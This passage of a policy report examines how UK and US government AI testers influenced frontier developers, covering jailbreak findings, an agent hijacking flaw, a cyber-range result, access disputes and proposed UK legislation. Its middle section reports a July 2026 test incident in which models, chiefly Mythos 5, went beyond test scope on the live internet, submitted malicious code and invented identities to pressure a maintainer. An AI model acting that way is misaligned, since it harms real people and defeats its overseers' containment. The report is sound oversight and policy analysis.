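| Success on simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
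| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes, for one system | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models beat them by up to 60% in relative terms. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for work with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with those who had only the internet.

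The report's hacking results were soon out of date. It described models that struggled with all but the easiest stages of a simulated attack, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

The safeguard results bear more directly on what companies do. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Some systems could be broken with basic attacks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The report's figure of roughly 40 times more effort comes from two tests, one that took 10 minutes and one that took 7 hours. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* overstates this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure compares two leading systems on biological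 misuse only, which is among the best-defended categories. AISI doesn't identify the systems, so they may come from different companies. The first test was also quick because a publicly known attack already worked.

Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI models, AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). According to the report, the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into building and testing them.

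AISI tested the weakly defended systems as well as the strong ones, so a government test is clearly not enough to produce good safeguards. This weakens the case that government tests drive improvement. AISI attributes the progress it did see to new safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. Government testers contribute directly only to the last of these, though they may still have mattered a good deal at the companies that worked with them most closely.

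### Fixes that companies credited to government testers

The most precise account concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product in July 2025. Its staff found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further work its staff built an attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

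This case is the best single piece of evidence that a government test changed a product, because OpenAI names the finder, describes the danger and says how long the fix took. Finding the attack also took an unusual mix of skills, since it combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses specific to AI. That makes it a little less likely that OpenAI's own testers were about to find it, although OpenAI did not say whether they were.

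From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. OpenAI says it "triaged" (sorted by urgency) more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI, which does not mean it fixed them all. Some reports led to engineering changes, others to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies or further training of the filters. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation, and OpenAI made a range of changes in response.

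OpenAI said that by the end, AISI considered the whole system substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account first. OpenAI also acknowledged that AISI's special access had exposed some failures that outsiders would have struggled to find. These were still worth fixing, but were less urgent than the ChatGPT Agent flaws, which outsiders could have exploited in a live product.

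Anthropic reported that testers from both governments examined several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Besides the redesign that followed one discovery, Anthropic said it patched some weaknesses and improved its detection in response to others. When it published its account, it was still working on the latest discovery, a universal jailbreak that the testers had produced with an automated system. Anthropic also credited the testers with challenging its assumptions about how much evidence a safety claim needs, how to monitor a deployed model and how quickly to respond to attacks. That advice could remain useful for longer than any individual patch, but Anthropic didn't name a procedure it changed as a result.

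Several organisations repeated these accounts, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies and referred readers to the companies' own posts. AISI did much the same in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, adding that the tests had benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed its account of the flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies appears to have checked the fixes.

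### Whether a test ever delayed a release

None of these accounts mentions a release that a government test delayed or stopped. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while AISI was still testing them, and it described the work as continuous rather than tied to a launch. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the aim is to fix vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use, but the companies' accounts only partly fit that aim. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after customers could already use the product, and government testers found some of Anthropic's weaknesses before deployment and others after it.

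This is weak evidence that tests never cause delays. A company that postponed a launch by a week to fix a weakness would have little reason to announce it. Testing during development can also make a delay unnecessary, because engineers can repair the safeguards while other staff prepare the launch.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of national security concerns, which forced the company to suspend access. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, allowing a wider release of Fable 5 and restoring access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved US organisations. Kumari does not link the controls to a CAISI test. Even if a test had informed the decision, the power to interrupt access came from export law, which CAISI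 does not administer.

### A test that agreed with the developer

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI deliberately planted no route to the goal.

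The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. AISI gave them no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in this set-up is probably higher than that. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

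The range was easier than a well-run company network in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' security features did not work in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI intends to correct this in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network. However, better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

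OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk under its own rules. AISI considers that its results support the rating, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, which also puts GPT-6 Astra's launch about three months before the result came out. The test therefore can't be the reason for the rating, and its publication came too late to affect that launch. (AISI may have told OpenAI more, and earlier, than it told the public.)

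The agreement still has some value. A developer has a motive to understate a danger that would oblige it to add safeguards, and a motive to overstate it because a frighteningly capable model is good publicity. An outside test that reaches the same answer makes either distortion less likely. Showing influence on the developer, though, would require a case in which AISI disagreed with a company's rating and the company changed it. Zero Energy doesn't provide one. It also doesn't compare companies, because all three models came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

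The NCSC, which advises organisations on defending their networks, responded publicly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged them to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He expects openly available models to reach similar hacking abilities during 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The government test shaped advice to every company with a network, an influence that a count of fixed flaws would not include.

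### The test that reached real people

Four months earlier, AISI's own testing had caused a security incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on hacking challenges in a total of 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, models in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

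Two of the seven models were responsible for all the misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. The 9 in 43 figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and later agents found and used them.

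The incident was possible because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, both of which were common practice in such tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, but general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI admitted that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

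AISI had some warning from its own research. In April 2026 it had reported that an AI agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Its findings on cheating came out four days before the first of the unsanctioned actions.

AISI and OpenAI give different accounts of what the models had been told. AISI said nobody had specifically instructed the agents not to exploit their internet access. OpenAI said both of its model's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade, Henrys reported in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*. Both accounts could be right if the prompt limited the scope of the task without spelling out rules for the internet. The difference matters for blame, since a model that ignores a clear prohibition is a bigger problem for its developer than one that exploits a gap in its instructions.

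AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the worst run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model reasons that it is being tested.

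Developers can probably learn more about how their models behave under pressure from the two studies than they would have from the original hacking scores. AISI also kept publishing unwelcome findings about companies whose cooperation it needs. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This is evidence against the worry that a tester dependent on voluntary access will be lenient with developers, but it covers only the findings AISI chose to publish.

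The incident hurt AISI's reputation for containing the models it tests. A government tester asks companies for their models in the most dangerous form, with the protections removed, on the understanding that it can contain them, and in July AISI failed to do so. Henrys wrote that the episode underscored how lax the safeguards around testing were, and the programmer Simon Willison introduced it on his blog with the words "It happened again" (Willison (2026)). Companies deciding whether to grant access now also have to weigh the risk that a tester will cause harm with their model and put their name in the headlines.

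Several things limited the damage. AISI discovered the problem itself, published its account within a week and named both models. Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily criticise it because they had just disclosed incidents of their own. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* noted that some commentators suspected the companies' incidents of being publicity stunts. AISI's account is less open to that suspicion because AISI had no product to sell and was reporting its own failings. Anthropic publicly thanked AISI for its leadership and called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

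The later actions of the institute's partners are a better measure than their statements. AISI's next major test included OpenAI's models, and the UK government promised the institute more money in October. Anthropic collaborated on the investigation but withheld its newest Claude model from AISI's pre-release tests in September. The dates alone don't show that the July incident was the reason.

AISI changed its practice more visibly than either developer did. It began building real-time monitoring and finer control over network access, and added checks that the intended solution to a task actually works. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI also scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and it kept the internet off throughout the Zero Energy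 runs. In October, AISI (2026) set out the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes at the company, but it responds to Anthropic's own incidents as well as AISI's, so the government test's contribution can't be separated out.

### Selection, authorship and the missing comparison

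The companies that wrote about their fixes are not a representative sample of the companies that governments test. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign US agreements, and each gave the testers deep access. The Trends Report shows that some other systems were vulnerable to basic, widely known attacks, but AISI did not name them, so outsiders would not know if their developers ignored the results. The published cases therefore probably overstate how much companies change after a typical test. They could also understate the total effect of testing, because companies and agencies have security reasons to keep many fixes secret.

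Everyone who wrote these accounts also had something to gain. OpenAI had been seeking relief from state AI laws, so it had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. The recently renamed CAISI needed to show its worth to the administration, and AISI needs results to justify its budget. These interests don't mean the fixes were invented, and the ChatGPT Agent account is specific enough that inventing it would have been risky. But none of the three would have benefited from reporting a flaw that a company declined to fix. The July incident report is easier to trust in this respect because AISI was describing its own mistakes.

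The hardest problem in measuring what testing changed is the lack of a comparison group of similar models that governments did not test. The nearest thing in the record is a comparison between types of misuse. AISI and OpenAI concentrated their joint work on biological misuse, and the Trends Report found the most progress there. That could be because government testing worked, or because companies already cared most about biological weapons and invited the testers in for that reason. AISI offers a third explanation, that categories with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to block without annoying ordinary customers.

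A developer could partly measure the effect of government testing with an experiment. For example, it could choose 20 categories of harmful request and give government testers a random 10. After the developer fixed the problems they found, a separate team would spend equal time attacking each of the 20 categories. If, hypothetically, jailbreaks took a median of six hours in the tested categories and four in the others, the two-hour difference would be an estimate of what the government's involvement had added. The estimate would probably be too low, because fixes in one category often strengthen others.

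## What happened when access or publication stopped

Accounts by companies and testers can't show what a developer would have done without government testing. Outsiders can get a rough idea by comparing the periods before and after an interruption in access or publication. There were two in 2026. Over the summer the US centre, CAISI, stopped publishing reports on the models it tested, though it still had access to them. In September Britain's AISI lost access to new American models for several weeks but could still publish.

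### How AISI lost access

Before the dispute, AISI had wide access to frontier models. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

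By then the US government had shown that it could cut off foreigners' access to AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the 12 June letter behind the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick told Anthropic to shut out all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer rather than try to sort them by nationality. Even after the controls were lifted, the Commons science committee warned in July that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

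On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and AISI did not get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that similar US organisations did have access. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and press coverage, such as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), treated the decision as a snub.

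Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 because of the model's limited release. Anthropic had made it available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and was working with the US government to widen access, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that no organisation outside the US had the model and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

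The letter makes it less likely that Anthropic was reacting to AISI's July testing incident, because the limit excluded everyone outside the US, not just AISI. OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in July, and OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. A senior US official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI declined to comment. Stan reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying.

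AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's "every" unless US testers had already finished with the model. They may have, since the White House had asked to go first and had not asked for a permanent ban.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Could AISI test it before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | By June 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No; US organisations only |
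| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not, at the White House's request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not, at the White House's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | Testing under way by 12 October |

AISI could presumably still use the September models as an ordinary customer once they were on sale, but only with the filters on and without inside information from the developer.

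On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, and credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan confirmed the next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he attributed the change to a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. Washington's own reasons are unclear because these accounts come from the British side.

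Narayan confirmed less than the headlines suggested. The only model he named was Google's, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. AISI was working on new OpenAI models again by 1 December, when it published the Zero Energy results, but Narayan left open whether it had received Mythos 5.1. Asked if the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

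### What the gap shows about British influence

AISI's access turned out to depend on the US government, which is not a party to its agreements with developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly complained about AISI's work, and the official's stated reason did not concern its quality. The companies had more to fear from the White House, which had interrupted Anthropic's business with a single letter in June.

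The earlier inequality for a company's decision to accept testing, *L* + *R* > *D* + *K*, omits the expected penalty from the company's home government. This penalty, *P*, belongs on the right-hand side with the other costs. In the invented example, the developer was $15 million better off accepting. A 5% chance of another suspension, costing $400 million, would make *P* $20 million, and the developer would refuse. AISI can offer better tests and tighter secrecy, but neither reduces *P*.

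The British government could also have threatened legislation. In August Narayan had said that ministers would consider it if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. When the arrangements partly failed a few weeks later, ministers turned to diplomacy. That worked quickly, which counts in favour of the voluntary system, but it also means the episode gives little evidence of whether a threat of British law influences American companies.

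It says even less about whether the models became more dangerous without AISI. Seventeen days is too short. AISI tested just over 30 models between November 2023 and the end of 2025, or about one every 26 days. If new models had arrived at random at that rate, roughly half of all 17-day periods would have contained no new test at all, dispute or no dispute. (The pace was probably faster by 2026, but not by enough to rescue the comparison.)

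Too much else also changed for anyone to attribute an improvement or decline in OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards that autumn to the missing British tests. AISI was rebuilding its test environments after July. Developers were disclosing incidents of their own, which gave them reasons to tighten safeguards whether or not AISI was testing their models. US policy was changing too. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters story, also covered a US task force's position that developers must report security incidents.

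OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a British test and, weeks later, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, apparently without one. Red-teamers might still learn something from a narrower comparison, spending equal time looking for universal jailbreaks in all three. The models differ in other ways, and OpenAI may have reused the same filters, so a small difference would not be informative. If Sol and Luna were much easier to break, especially in the categories AISI usually probes, that would be the first evidence about outcomes from an untested model.

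### The US centre stops reporting

The trouble at CAISI started when its new director, Collin Burns, was dismissed in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The White House also became involved in about April, when Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre. This account comes from a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information, whose report CNA summarised. Cairncross's office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back from Britain, so he had a hand in both running the American testers and deciding when the British ones could start.

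The date of the publishing halt is not public. It had begun by August, when members of Congress started asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems were performing. It probably began no earlier than June, because the centre's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which came out that month, is public. The halt seems to concern test results. NIST still has its draft guide on measuring uplift out for comment, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad to describe the current position.

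There is no official explanation for the halt either. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and replied with a general statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and continued US leadership. The halt may have resulted from the testing framework that the White House finalised in August and, according to CBS News, kept confidential, since a centre can't easily keep publishing if it tests under a confidential framework. This is a guess based on the timing, and the halt may have come before the framework.

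In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by 8 November staff had already been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that politics will now shape decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". There is some evidence for these fears. The administration removed a qualified director, reportedly over his ties to a company it was in a dispute with, and the test reports stopped without explanation after White House officials gained a role in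 running the centre.

Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The hope of more influence is also plausible, because a tiny agency with an acting director does not frighten frontier developers the way a White House request evidently does, judging by what happened in September. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

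Both readings could be right, since an office can gain influence within government while the public learns less from it. If so, the centre's private findings would affect developers more, but its public findings would no longer matter. Customers choosing between models and researchers studying whether the tests are useful would both be worse off.

The episode is a weak before-and-after test of publication, though. If companies took the centre seriously because of publicity, they should have become less careful once it ended, but nobody outside has the data to check. The threat of publicity was also limited beforehand, at least for American firms. The most obvious examples from 2026, the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, embarrassed Chinese developers. The five big American developers had signed their agreements by May, before the halt, so their signatures don't show that they prefer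 private tests either. The export controls, the June executive order and a run of hacking incidents also fell within the same few months, and a set of voluntary commitments to the White House followed in September.

### The parliamentary case for legal powers

The September dispute strengthened an existing argument in Britain for an AI regulator. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator with power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

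*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, gives the fullest account of the limits of voluntary cooperation. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. AISI lost access in September, but there is no public example of AISI and a developer disagreeing over a rating, since AISI agreed with OpenAI about Zero Energy.

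Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the evidence showed that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contract terms that discourage staff from speaking up.

The committee identifies ten gaps in British law. The right-hand column gives the remedies or reasons that go with them.

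| Gap | What the committee wants, or why it objects |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions of unacceptable harm | Ministers, answerable to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept |
| Powers of access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| Independent verification | Developers must substantiate their safety claims, and a regulator can require outsiders to check them |
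| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and a regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| Safety evidence before release | Independent scrutiny comes before deployment, and again after material changes to a system |
| Incident reporting | Reporting of incidents and near misses becomes compulsory |
| Power to stop | A regulator can delay or prohibit a release, or suspend a service |
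| Irreversible release | Developers can't reliably recall some models once people have copied them |
| Liability and redress | The law makes clear who is responsible along the supply chain |
| Whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

It wants ministers to close these gaps through an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would continue to supply technical evidence. Araujo and colleagues suggested the same division of labour in 2024 to protect the institutes from capture. A separate regulator could also hold AISI to the same containment rules as the companies, which matters because AISI runs dangerous tests itself and its containment failed in July.

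The committee itself experienced how little leverage Parliament has over AISI. In a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Earlier sections relied on Parliament as one of the few checks on a publicly funded tester, but this episode suggests that the check is slow.

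### Would a law reach the models?

The committee concedes that the main practical difficulty is that firms based in the US and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. The government made a similar point on 11 September, when it rejected a proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning model. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

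That answer is a stronger argument against a power to switch models off than against a power to test them. Parliament can set conditions on what companies sell in Britain, wherever they have their headquarters. A more useful question is how such a law would have affected the particular models that AISI missed.

A British law making AISI's test a condition of sale would probably have changed nothing for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to US organisations. If the September launch of Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models included Britain, a statute could have made the test a condition of that launch. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have had a British legal duty that conflicted with a White House request, and the easiest solution would have been to launch later in Britain. The delay would have hurt British customers, though it might also have given Washington a reason to finish its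 review sooner. A British law could reach Google DeepMind most easily because its headquarters are in London, and Google's model was the only one Narayan could name in October.

A power of access would add little for open-weight models, because AISI can already test them without permission. A British regulator also has no means of recalling a Chinese model.

Australia is in a similar position and plans to make testing compulsory, though none of its proposals is law yet. On 10 November, the government announced that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these rules. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, reports that a parliamentary committee then suggested that companies training models offshore could comply through the network of AI safety institutes.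 This would spare companies a separate test in every country, but it would leave Australia relying on the American and British institutes, one of which no longer publishes its test results and the other of which has just had its access interrupted.

### Would compulsion spoil cooperation?

The other objection is that companies share more when they cooperate voluntarily than a law could make them share, as Anthropic did when it worked with government testers on its safeguards. A law can require a company to hand over a copy of a model, but it can't easily make engineers mention, unprompted, which filters worry them. Once a tester's findings can lead to a ban, company lawyers will want to read every message before it is sent.

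Keeping the regulator separate from AISI only partly solves this problem, because developers will still be careful with AISI if its evidence goes to a body that can halt a release. Narayan has objected to legislation for a different reason, telling the human rights committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is going.

However, a legal minimum doesn't stop a company from offering more, and free expert testing would be as useful to it as before. OpenAI had already backed compulsory audits in July. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that the company has also called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment for the biggest developers, with the reasonable caution that rich companies can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals. The cooperation argument also looked stronger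 before September, when goodwill still seemed enough to secure access. A power limited to access for testing would probably reduce goodwill only slightly. A power to stop a release would reduce it more and needs more careful thought.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) starts from the same dispute and proposes making AISI less dependent on early access. AISI could help develop its Inspect toolkit into an industry standard, help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on how to verify what AI systems and agents are doing. This would keep the institute useful if Washington cut off access again, but it would not replace the chance to find flaws before a model reaches the public.

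### What ministers have done

The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. So far it has partly met the committee's concerns on one gap, incident reporting. In his October speech, Narayan promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with protecting essential services, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told the magazine that much would depend on how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". He also argued that reporting duties achieve little if nobody monitors the agents as they run, since OpenAI's agent in an Australian government health portal took months to come to light.

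Ministers are still asking for access and the power to stop a release. At the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four guardrails for international agreement, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. In the 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent, offers them AISI's independent evaluations and announces a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but he does not commit to a bill.

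## Audits of company documents and surveys of firms

Britain has no law that sets safety rules for frontier developers. The nearest thing to one is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, its own written rules on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Outsiders can read, date and score these documents, so they can look for government influence across the industry, not just at the two companies that wrote about their fixes.

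### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed at the summit, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the US, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. They promised to:

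- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate"
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not
- make named people inside the company responsible for all this
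- tell the public how they were doing it, and give governments more detail than they could safely publish.

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company later changed its approach, it was to say so publicly and give its reasons.

The text has no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. It also defines a company's home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so an American company that follows the text closely owes its confidential details to the US government, even though Britain helped to collect the signatures.

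### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has tracked these documents from the start.

Counts of the companies that broke their promise differ slightly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM only summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included, and notes that none of the three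 Chinese signatories had published a framework. Eight seems fairer, since the companies promised frameworks for severe risks.

Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026, well over a year after the deadline. The only sanction the UK government can apply to either company is to publicly point this out.

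### How auditors scored the frameworks

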